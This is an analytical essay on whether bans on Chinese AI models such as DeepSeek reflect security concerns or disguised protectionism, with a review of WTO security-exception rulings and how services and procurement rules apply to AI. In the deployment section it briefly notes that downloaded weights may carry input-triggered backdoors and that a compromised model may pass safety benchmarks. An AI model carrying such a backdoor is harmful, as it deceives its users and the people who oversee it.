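# Telling security-motivated AI restrictions apart from disguised protectionism

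## Restrictions on foreign AI models and the two explanations for them

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that bars the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies' computer systems. The department cited national security, and China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States was overstretching that concept (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). China's Commerce Ministry called the security reason a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

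The dispute predates the order and involves more than one company. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and several American states acted the same month. Governments that take such steps cite national security. Critics answer that the steps also shield home developers from cheaper rivals, and they make this charge against other governments as well as Washington. Fedasiuk (2026), who favours tighter American rules, warned in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* against copying China's "own protectionist playbook". Here, a foreign AI model is any model whose developer falls under another state's jurisdiction, regardless of who runs the model or where.

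### Three ways of using a foreign model

What a ban achieves depends on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, a hosted service, people use the model through the developer's own app or its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model runs on someone else's servers, which receive the user's data. Fedasiuk points out that each API request carries the user's query, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for DeepSeek's V3 model, so a startup that builds a coding assistant on V3 sends pieces of its own code to China with every call. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. A ban on hosted use stops this data from going where the Chinese state could obtain it.

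A third party can also host the model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to put its Kimi K3 model on their clouds and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Under such a deal, the user's data go to the American host. The contract determines whether the developer can see any of the data, and this was still unsettled in those talks. A ban on third-party hosting therefore stops little or no data from reaching China, though it does stop the developer from receiving its share of the revenue. Any security benefit must come mainly from preventing what the model itself might do inside a customer's systems.

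The remaining way is to download the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can modify the model and run it on their own machines, and no data need leave the user's building. The weights themselves may still pose a risk. They may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, or the model may help criminals with requests that other models refuse. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that most models described as "open" come with their weights but not the training data that would show what went into them.

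A ban on downloaded weights is also the hardest to enforce. Fedasiuk considers a general prohibition unworkable because dozens of sites host copies and because it would cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Those makers include established firms such as Thomson Reuters, which adapted Alibaba's Qwen model for document review, and the legal technology company Harvey, which built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. A regulator has to decide whether such products still count as foreign. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) urges policymakers to start with a detailed picture of how people deploy the models.

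### The instruments

Governments have used or proposed the following measures, listed roughly from narrow to broad.

- A device ban keeps a product off government equipment, as when the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) prohibited DeepSeek's applications on state-owned devices and state wireless networks.
- Procurement exclusion stops agencies from buying a supplier's products; in the United States a council that Congress created in 2018 recommends exclusions, and separate departments then issue them for civilian, defence and intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.
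- An official warning tells companies or the public about a risk and leaves the decision to them.
- Liability rules for hosts would make platforms that distribute or run a model answer for harm it causes, a duty that Fedasiuk found in no regulatory framework as of April 2026.
- The US Entity List obliges suppliers to obtain a licence before they send American technology to a named foreign firm, and since January 2025 it has included the Chinese developer Z.ai.
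- The US Commerce Department's supply-chain rules for information technology allow it to prohibit or put conditions on products linked to a foreign adversary, a power it has used against Chinese connected cars and that Fedasiuk would extend to models on American clouds.
- A market-wide ban forbids anyone in the country to offer the model, or even to use it.

The order of the list is only approximate. A warning reaches everyone but is not binding, while the Entity List binds suppliers to the listed firm but does not by itself stop an American company from running that firm's published weights. The DeepSeek order of 2026 is a procurement exclusion, so private businesses can keep using the company's models. Measures also differ in which developers they cover. Virginia's order covers one developer, whereas Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use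 of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would have kept DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices.

### Adoption and price

The commercial stakes have grown quickly, though no single count covers all use of AI models. Many of the published figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that developers use to send requests to models from many companies. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), it handled 210 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion. The Chinese share was therefore 53% or more, depending on how much of the remaining use went to Chinese models. The count omits developers' own APIs, the big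 cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines.

Reports differ on Chinese models' share of American companies' token usage on OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60% for the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CNBC figures, published in July, that stay above 30% in every week from 8 February and peak at 46%. Bloomberg and CNBC may have counted different customers or different weeks, but both describe a steep rise from around a tenth the year before.

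Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models from all countries at 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, took nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms serving open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. In the same data, reported by Nolan, Anthropic's share of businesses was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Chinese models do lead within the smaller market for open models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in November 2026 that 89% of what American companies spend on open models goes to Chinese ones, as 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*.

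Download counts are a rough measure of which models people run for themselves. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026 from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated testing inflates the total, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one. In scientific papers that worked with one model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

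These figures measure commercial rivalry better than exposure to espionage, because none of them shows how much data reaches China. OpenRouter counts a token the same whether a Chinese model processes it on an American host's servers or DeepSeek processes it on its own servers in China. A model, once downloaded, may run without any outside server.

Price explains much of the growth. The fairest comparison is between models of equal ability, and Luong gives one for January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a composite of benchmarks, but a million tokens, three-quarters input and one-quarter output, cost $1.20 for Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 for GPT-5.2. More recent gaps look wider, but the comparisons are less exact. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*, compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5,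 at $5.00, without matching the two for ability. An OpenRouter employee quoted by The Decoder put the usual discount on Chinese open models at 60 to 90%.

Part of that discount comes from government support. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises users' access to models and that some Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. American developers can fairly call this unequal competition, but that trade grievance doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

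### The security explanation and the protection explanation

According to the security explanation, officials restrict a foreign model because they believe it gives another state, or criminals, a way to do harm, and they would impose much the same restriction if no domestic developer sold anything similar. They can make this case without proof of past abuse. Chinese law can compel a developer to cooperate in secret, and nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading through billions of parameters. Fedasiuk adds that a compromised model may pass the leading safety benchmarks. A government that waited for an incident would suffer the harm it wants to prevent, and by then the model might be built into thousands of other products.

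According to the protection explanation, the restriction is disguised protectionism, meaning that officials justify it by another aim but it would not exist, or would be narrower, without the wish to shield domestic producers. These producers have a clear incentive to seek protection. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, by an estimate that Luong cites, and they now face products of similar quality at a quarter of the price. A restriction can help them without covering the whole market. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Zhang quotes, argues that procurement bans, limits on defence suppliers and congressional investigations together raise the compliance costs and political risks for any American company that uses a Chinese model. Zhang was writing for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a clear interest in the dispute,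 but the mechanism is plausible because a firm that sells to both the government and private customers may prefer to keep a single, approved model.

Much of the evidence people cite fits both the security explanation and the protectionist one. As a foreign model gains users, it offers a foreign intelligence service more to read and takes more customers from domestic competitors. Both explanations therefore predict a ban on a strong foreign rival, probably soon after it becomes strong. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other. For the bare fact that a government has banned a successful foreign model, the ratio is close to one, so that fact should hardly change anyone's opinion about the motive.

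Secrecy makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. The American council that recommends exclusions considers both public and non-public information, so outsiders may see the same short notice whether the evidence behind it is strong or almost nonexistent. The DeepSeek order was dated late July, almost three months before it was published.

Both explanations may also be true. Fedasiuk lists four threats to American national security from Chinese models: poisoned software, intelligence collection, help for malicious users, and "economic displacement", the prospect that cheap Chinese models will erode the value of American investment in AI. An official who accepts the whole list has a security motive and a commercial one in the same argument, and feels no need to disguise either. Mixed motives are the normal case because many people in legislatures, agencies and the White House shape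 a typical measure.

They do not all have the same consequence. If the fear of espionage would have produced an identical ban by itself, the wish to help home firms changed nothing, however loudly someone voiced it, and the ban is not disguised protectionism on the definition above. If neither motive had enough support to carry the measure alone, the ban would not exist without the commercial one, so the definition applies even though the security concern was sincere. Security may also explain why a ban exists while commerce explains its breadth, for instance where a rule against an app that sends data abroad grows to cover weights on a local machine. But a fear of backdoors could lead to the same extension, so the extension alone does not establish a commercial motive.

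### Three questions that debate runs together

Arguments about these restrictions often confuse officials' motives, the measure's effects, and whether the measure would be justified regardless of motive. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's word "pretext" is a claim about motive, which only evidence of how officials reached the decision can support, such as drafts, meeting records, and who asked for what and when. Ma's prediction that American agencies will pay more for AI is a claim about effects, and it could be correct even if officials adopted the ban in good faith. Fedasiuk's case for disclosure rules and minimum safety standards over a general prohibition is about justification. Fedasiuk weighs the risk removed against the drawbacks and considers whether another measure would work as well.

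Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A ban may stop a real leak even if a domestic developer lobbied for it purely out of self-interest. An official who gives no thought to industry may also choose a measure that doesn't stop the leak. For example, if an agency deletes DeepSeek's app but keeps an American program that forwards queries to DeepSeek's servers, the data still go to China.

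## How World Trade Organization panels test a security claim

Between 2019 and 2022, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels decided in four cases whether a government could defend a trade restriction as a security measure. A panel usually consists of three trade experts who hear a single dispute. None of the cases concerned AI, and it is uncertain whether the WTO's rules on goods cover AI models, though its agreements on services and government procurement have similar security exceptions. The panels' method still carries over to AI restrictions. They had to decide what a government must show before anyone should accept its stated security reason, sometimes when there was very little evidence behind it.

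### What Article XXI allows

The exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods. Under paragraph (b), a member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action fits one of three circumstances:

- it relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or to the materials they come from;
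- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (a) also lets a member keep back any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

The legal dispute is over how much the words "which it considers" let a member decide for itself. On the narrowest reading, the member decides only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, it also decides whether a war or an emergency exists. The exception is then self-judging, meaning the member alone interprets it and no tribunal reviews the result.

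The drafters knew that countries could abuse a wide exception. The WTO's panel report in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first ruling on the clause, quotes a discussion they had in Geneva in July 1947. The Dutch delegate feared a very big loophole. A country might, for example, call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency and develop its own farming on the ground that it needed as much food as possible. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, answered that the exception had to allow for real security needs without being so broad that countries could use it for "measures which really have a commercial purpose". *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) reports from the American archives that officials in Washington changed "international emergency" to "emergency in international relations" to make clear that an economic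 emergency did not qualify.

### The test from the Russian transit case

Ukraine brought the case over restrictions that Russia introduced between 2014 and 2016. Lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan could no longer cross directly into Russia and had to go through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. Goods needed special permission to make the journey if Russia and its customs-union partners charged an import duty on them, or if they were on a Russian sanctions list that consisted largely of food. Russia did not defend the restrictions under ordinary trade rules. It argued that the panel could not review them because Russia had invoked Article XXI. It would not describe the emergency directly, and instead asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions.

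The panel rejected the argument that it had no power to review the security claim. It then worked out a test, which both sides in the next security case accepted.

The panel first considered whether there was an emergency, which it treated as an objective fact for a panel to establish. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Because states have political and economic differences all the time, these count only if they give rise to defence or military interests, or to an interest in keeping law and public order. The member must also have acted during the emergency. The panel found sufficient evidence of an emergency in UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which recognised an armed conflict, and in the sanctions that several countries had imposed on Russia. It did not consider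 who was to blame for the situation.

The member must next name the essential security interest it is protecting. The panel said such interests relate to a state's core functions of protecting its territory and people from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home. Members may generally decide what those functions require, but they must state the interest well enough to "demonstrate [its] veracity".

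Members must act in good faith when they choose what counts as an essential security interest. The panel's "glaring example" of bad faith is a clear case of disguised protectionism, in which a member escapes its trade commitments simply by "re-labelling trade interests" as essential security interests (paragraph 7.133).

Good faith also applies to the link between the interest and the measure. Under what the panel called a minimum requirement of plausibility, measures must be "not implausible as measures protective of these interests". A government need not show that its measure works, or even that it probably works. The measure fails only if it is so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that one cannot plausibly believe the government adopted it for protection. If the measure passes this test, the government alone judges whether it is necessary. The panel therefore does not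 look for a less restrictive alternative, although it would under the GATT's exceptions for aims such as health.

### How specific the government has to be

Under paragraph 7.135, the further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specifically a government must state its security interests, because the military interests at stake are less obvious. Russia's dispute was close to the "hard core" of war, and the panel accepted a statement that it called allusive and only "minimally satisfactory".

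A government that bans an AI model from a country with which it is at peace would have to give a more specific reason than "national security". Officials would have to say what they fear, for instance that a hosted service sends civil servants' queries to servers where a foreign intelligence agency can demand them. A panel can then compare that fear with the measure. In this example, the ban should also cover other services that send queries to the same place, and the fear gives no reason to forbid a copy of the model that runs offline. A government that had relabelled a trade interest would find it harder to give a specific reason that matched its measure, so vagueness in peacetime is some evidence of a pretext, though it is little evidence of one in wartime.

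A vague security claim is not strong evidence of protectionism, because officials may also be vague to protect an intelligence source, and Article XXI(a) allows them to withhold information. The Russian panel did not settle what follows when a government withholds nearly everything. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite two lawyers who would limit the right to withhold information. Isabelle Van Damme argues that if secrecy alone could meet the government's burden of proof, the complaining country could hardly argue its case. Michael Hahn proposed in 1991 that a state that refuses a panel's requests for information might lose the protection of the security exception.

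### Economic motives behind measures that passed

Every Russian measure passed the test. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen then looked at trade data that the panel had not examined and found signs of an economic motive.

Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to $1.07 billion in 2014. They fell again from $713 million in 2015 to $400 million in 2016, the year Russia imposed the Belarus detour and the ban on dutiable goods. These figures are better evidence of harm than of motive, especially since Ukraine's exports were shrinking in most markets at the time. But in 2017 exports recovered elsewhere, even to Russia, while those to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did not.

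The choice of goods is more revealing. Apart from goods on the sanctions list, the 2016 ban applied only to goods that carried an import duty. Steel pipeline tubes with a heavy concrete shell were duty-free, so the ban did not cover them, though it did cover other tubes in the same customs category. Railway passenger coaches with a top speed between 140 and 250 km/h carried a 10% duty and came under the ban, while faster coaches were duty-free and did not. This difference in speed has no obvious bearing on the security of Russia's border. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen argue that a security measure would have stopped all the traffic or selected goods by a security criterion. They conclude that Russia's reasons were economic and geopolitical, and that the measures may have been retaliation for Ukraine's closer ties with the European Union.

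Their case has gaps. They explain the selection by tariff revenue, but acknowledge that banning dutiable goods reduces that revenue. They suggest that the loss was negligible for Russia and that this criterion covered most of the trade. A state in an armed conflict may also want to weaken its opponent's economy for security reasons, and they leave open whether Article XXI would allow that.

The panel did not resolve these questions because its test did not require it to. Ukraine had argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel agreed that they were a direct response to the agreement, but called this "only a partial explanation", since the agreement was itself part of the quarrel that led to the emergency. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen call this assessment of plausibility circular because the panel used the same facts to prove the emergency and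 to prove that the measures protected Russia from it. But they accept that the result fits the design of Article XXI, which lets the member decide what is necessary.

Passing the plausibility step is poor evidence that security was the real motive, because almost every sincere security measure will pass and so will most protectionist ones, as long as there is a real crisis and the government can name a threat connected with it. Failing is much stronger evidence that security wasn't the motive, since officials who sincerely fear a threat seldom choose a measure that has nothing to do with it.

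### Saudi Arabia: one measure passes and another fails

The next case produced such a failure. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began retransmitting channels from beIN, a Qatari sports network, to Saudi viewers. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, whose security exception has the same wording as Article XXI(b).

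*WTO: Panel Report on sports piracy in Saudi Arabia*, published by IRIS Legal Observations, summarises the two breaches that the panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* found in June 2020. Saudi measures had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights in court, and the authorities had not applied criminal procedures to beoutQ. The panel then asked whether the security exception excused either breach. It accepted that there was an emergency, partly because states so rarely cut off all relations. It also accepted the stated interest of protecting Saudi citizens, territory and government from terrorism and extremism.

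The United Arab Emirates, a third party to the proceedings, argued that the panel should not separate individual measures from the overall decision to sever relations with Qatar. On that approach, a sound reason for the break would have justified every measure taken as part of it. The panel nevertheless considered the two measures separately. Denying lawyers to a Qatari company fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris, so this measure passed. Prosecuting beoutQ for piracy would not have required any contact with Qataris, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries. The panel saw no plausible connection between failing to prosecute beoutQ and protecting Saudi Arabia from terrorism.

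Qatar had claimed that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to build up its own media industry. The ruling does not establish this, since political hostility to a Qatari company would explain the failure to prosecute just as well. But the ruling does show that the plausibility requirement can be useful when a panel applies it to each measure separately. A panel that took the same approach to a broad AI ban would assess its parts one by one, so a sound reason for restricting a hosted service would not automatically justify a ban on downloaded weights.

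### Steel: a trade problem is not an emergency

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. China and three other members complained to the World Trade Organization. The US Commerce Department had given three main reasons for the duties: imports were displacing domestic metal, the domestic industry was suffering as a result, and the world had too much capacity to produce both metals.

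*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, follows the argument through the proceedings. The United States maintained from the start that no panel could review its decision. It turned to the emergency clause only in its second written submission, and was still adding overcapacity arguments in its closing statement at the last meeting. In December 2022 the panel held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to a war in gravity. It treated displaced sales and the industry's difficulties as domestic concerns. Overcapacity was an international problem, but governments were working on it together in bodies such as the G20's steel forum, and the panel did not find that it had caused critical or serious international tensions. In its report on China's complaint, the panel concluded that Article XXI did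 not justify the duties or the exemptions for countries such as Australia and Brazil.

The blog post objects that this makes the exception a last resort. A government that seeks a diplomatic solution weakens its own claim of an emergency, even though states often negotiate and take security measures at the same time. The post also suggests that the United States might have won if it had described the emergency clearly and early.

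The panel stopped at the question of whether there was an emergency, so it never tested whether the duties had a plausible connection with defence. A 2019 post on the same blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, argued that American military operations abroad could well count as an emergency, but that it would be very difficult to connect steel tariffs with the security interests involved in those operations.

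A US Defense Department memo supports that doubt. In early 2018, before the duties took effect, Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Commerce Department that the military needed only about 3% each of American steel and aluminium production. He did not believe that the problems Commerce had found would keep defence programmes from getting the metal they needed. Mattis did agree that unfairly traded imports impaired national security, but he preferred targeted tariffs to global ones and worried about the effect on allies.

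The memo is useful evidence of motive because it predates the decision and comes from the department that a shortage would have hurt most. It weakens the claim that the armed forces needed protection from imports on this scale, but not the United States' broader economic-security argument that a shrinking industry might be unable to raise production in a future emergency.

### Hong Kong: a threshold of gravity

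The other ruling of December 2022 concerned a United States rule, in place since November 2020, that goods made in Hong Kong be marked "China". The United States said it was responding to China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and of its people's rights, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The WTO's report on the case, *US – Origin Marking Requirement*, confirmed that a panel may review whether one of the listed circumstances exists. It also found that the rule treated Hong Kong's products less favourably than those of other places.

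The panel accepted that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong. But it ruled that the situation had not "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). The panel held that an emergency requires something like a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

This defeat does not prove that the labelling rule was protectionist. A label that reads "China" instead of "Hong Kong" does very little for American producers, and nothing in the ruling suggests that the concern about human rights was insincere. The rule failed and Russia's ban on dutiable goods passed because only Russia's situation was grave enough to meet the emergency requirement. That requirement tests how serious a crisis is, and the result reveals little about why a government acted.

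A ban on a foreign AI model would probably meet the same obstacle if the two governments still traded and negotiated with each other. The ban might be easier to defend under the clause on supplying a military establishment, at least if armed forces use the model. None of the four rulings was decided on that clause, so its limits are largely untested.

### The case for leaving security to governments

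The United States has rejected this line of cases under presidents of both parties. In the Hong Kong dispute, the *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) from the Office of the US Trade Representative described essential security as an "inherently political and subjective judgment" reserved for each member. On this view, the words "which it considers" apply to everything that follows them, so each member also decides for itself whether an emergency exists.

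The argument for letting states judge their own security claims is practical as well as textual. The United States argued in the Russian case that a tribunal has no legal criteria for judging what a state considers essential to its security. Panelists also have no intelligence service, and because Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold security information, they may never see the evidence that persuaded it to act. They could easily mistake a well-founded but secret reason for an empty one, and the state would face the resulting danger.

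In March 2026 the United States also argued, in a paper to WTO members, that litigation over essential security drags the WTO into political conflicts and makes it less useful as a place to negotiate. It called such litigation futile, because no government would, or should be expected to, withdraw a measure that it considers essential to its security. It added that many other members have taken a similar view when their own security measures were questioned, and that numerous bilateral and regional trade agreements, even between close allies, leave the same judgment to governments.

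The United States wants WTO members to adopt an authoritative interpretation, a formal decision on what the treaty means. It would state that each member decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If a member invoked the exception, a panel would only "note the invocation" in its report.

In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed a similar interpretation, but it pointed countries that lost trade to a remedy called a non-violation claim. In such a claim, a country argues that a measure, though lawful, has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect from the treaty, and it asks for compensation or some other adjustment. The restricting government could keep its measure, and no panel would have to decide whether the security reason was genuine. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*,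 a post comparing the two plans, notes that the 2024 paper emphasised this remedy. The essential-security section of the 2026 paper does not mention it, and the post asks whether the offer still stands.

### The replies

The main reply to the American reading is that the list of circumstances would not limit anything if a member could decide for itself that an emergency existed. Trade commitments would then depend on what the panel in the Russia case called a "mere expression of the unilateral will" of each member. The list might still guide a conscientious government, but it would not stop one looking for a pretext.

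The drafting history also supports the panels' reading, though not on every point. The WTO panel in the Russian case relied on the historian Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's internal papers from 1947. The War Department's representative had proposed that each member should have independent power to interpret the exception. Others feared that some countries would abuse that power, and one delegate said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to allow an escape under a "simple pretext" of national security. The side that feared abuse won the delegation's vote, so members would judge necessity for themselves, but not the other elements of the clause.

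The United States can point to a different exchange from that summer, in which Australia's delegate asked whether security measures would remain subject to dispute settlement. The American delegate answered that nobody could claim that a measure taken under the exception violated the charter, but that a country affected by it should still be able to seek redress. This answer is close to the 2024 idea of compensation without a finding of violation, but it does not settle the disputed question of who decides whether a measure falls under the exception.

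The panels can fairly answer the complaint about competence, because they claimed less power than the American argument implies. The panel in the Russian case did not say who was responsible for the conflict with Ukraine, and it left the necessity of the measures to Russia. A panel can establish that a war is going on, or that a government has given no specific reason for a ban, without seeing intelligence files. The complaint has more force in milder crises, where the facts are less public and governments must give more detail under the sliding scale.

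Events have supported the American prediction about compliance. After the Hong Kong ruling, a spokesperson for the Trade Representative told Semafor that the United States did not intend to remove the marking requirement. But a ruling can be informative even if the losing government ignores it. The proceedings in the steel case produced a public record of what the United States said it was protecting, and when it said so. A panel that merely noted the invocation would have no reason to ask a government for this explanation, and outsiders would lose one of the few occasions when a government has to give one.

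A non-violation claim concerns a measure's effects, so compensation would not reveal the motive either. But it could discourage disguised protectionism, because shielding a home industry is less attractive if the government must pay for the trade it blocks. A government that feared a real threat would face the same cost but would presumably accept it more readily.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

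A panel's report becomes binding on the parties only when the WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it. An appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

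Of the four rulings, only the Russian one has been adopted, and only there did every measure pass the security test. Neither side appealed it, and the members adopted it in April 2019. Saudi Arabia appealed the intellectual property report on 28 July 2020, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong reports in January 2023, and USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* page lists the Hong Kong dispute as pending.

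## Whether trade rules reach an AI model, and the stricter tests they offer

Trade law most clearly covers a foreign AI model when people use it as a hosted service. How it treats downloaded weights is unclear, and it gives China almost no way to challenge what another government decides to buy. Where the rules apply, a government that can't rely on the security exception must defend its restriction under one of the ordinary exceptions, for aims such as privacy or public order. Panels judge those defences much more strictly than security claims, and anyone assessing a ban can use the same tests even if no panel could hear the case.

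### Hosted models as services

An American company that sends queries to a model on a server in China is importing a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to any government measure that affects such trade. It dates from 1994 and does not mention AI, but WTO judges have read its terms to cover later technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on "sound recording distribution services" included music sold online, although China objected that it knew of no such business when it negotiated. The United States brought that case and argued that a commitment extends to new ways of delivering a service, so it would have difficulty arguing the opposite about AI. Soprana concludes in a thesis on AI governance and trade law that the GATS covers an AI policy to the extent that it affects trade in services.

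Under the most-favoured-nation rule, which applies to nearly all services, a government may not treat one member's suppliers worse than another's. Two further duties apply only in sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. Market access rules out quotas, and national treatment rules out favouring domestic suppliers. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing. Many schedules rely on a United Nations product list from 1991. A general chatbot that writes code, answers questions and searches documents is hard to place on that list because it could fit several categories. An AI system that diagnoses skin cancer would probably count as a medical service, so a commitment on data processing alone would not help its developer.

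Article XIV *bis* of the GATS repeats the security exception for goods almost word for word, but adds a duty to inform the WTO's services council of security measures "to the fullest extent possible". None of the four security rulings concerned this article, though a panel would probably read the shared wording the same way. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes ending panel review under both exceptions, which would also protect bans on hosted models.

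### Downloaded weights

Model weights are harder to classify. A hard disk containing them would enter a country as a good, but almost everyone downloads them, and WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s over whether electronically delivered software is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, calls the legal status of generative AI unresolved. It argues that classifying all generative AI as goods is untenable, and analyses national AI rules as restrictions on services.

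That approach works less well for a model that someone downloads and runs at home. The developer may charge nothing and have no further contact with the user. The download may come from an American library such as Hugging Face, so a ban would directly restrict an American distributor. When an American cloud company runs the model, the foreign developer may receive only a share of the revenue. China could still argue that a ban on weights harms its developers' trade, but it would first have to show which service they supply across the border.

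### Government purchasing

The general rules on goods and services largely exempt purchases that a government makes for its own use. A separate Government Procurement Agreement covers some of these purchases, but it binds only the members that have joined it, and only for the agencies and purchases each member lists. China applied to join in 2007. According to Grier (2025), in *WTO Procurement Agreement Modest Developments in 2025*, China was still negotiating in December 2025 and had made its last market-access offer in 2019. One obstacle had been China's insistence on transitional measures reserved for developing countries. In September 2025 China said it would no longer seek such treatment in WTO negotiations.

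Even members of the agreement may take any action they consider necessary for their essential security interests in "procurement indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". Unlike the exceptions for goods and services, this exception does not require a war or an emergency.

### What China could challenge

A device ban is hard to classify as either purchasing or regulation. Global Trade Alert's *Ban on DeepSeek and Manus artificial intelligence applications for state networks* classifies Tennessee's 2025 measure as a procurement restriction. But an official who installs a free app buys nothing, so the exemption for purchasing may not apply. *The UK Ban of TikTok* argues that such a measure may breach national treatment and the GATS. The question is unsettled, but a complaint would bring little commercial benefit because private customers can still use the product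 under a device ban.

China has no rights under the procurement agreement, so it could not use that agreement to challenge the American order excluding DeepSeek from government systems. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers third-party services built with DeepSeek's models. A European or Japanese company that sold such a service might have a claim through its own government, which has joined the agreement. The United States could then invoke the agreement's security exception.

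A market-wide ban on a hosted service is much more exposed to challenge under trade rules. JURIST's *Indian Ban on Chinese Apps* (2020) argues that India's ban amounted to a quota of zero for Chinese apps, which the market-access rule forbids in sectors where India has made commitments. China complained more broadly at the WTO in October 2020, after India and the United States had restricted Chinese apps. It said the American measures against TikTok and WeChat violated commitments on computer, telecommunications, advertising and other services, and were more burdensome than necessary. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *App Bans and International Trade Obligations* (2020), the United States replied that a thorough review had found specific security risks, but it did not cite the WTO security exception.

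China has its own reasons to be cautious about suing. Experts warned that other governments would probably countersue over the foreign apps and websites China blocks, Bermingham reported in *TikTok, WeChat bans by US and India broke WTO rules, China says*.

### Necessity and the less restrictive alternative

A government that could not defend a market-wide ban under the security exception could turn to the ordinary exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which resemble those for goods in Article XX of the GATT. Article XIV allows measures necessary to protect public morals or public order, or to enforce lawful domestic rules on matters such as the privacy of personal data. A footnote limits the public-order ground to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

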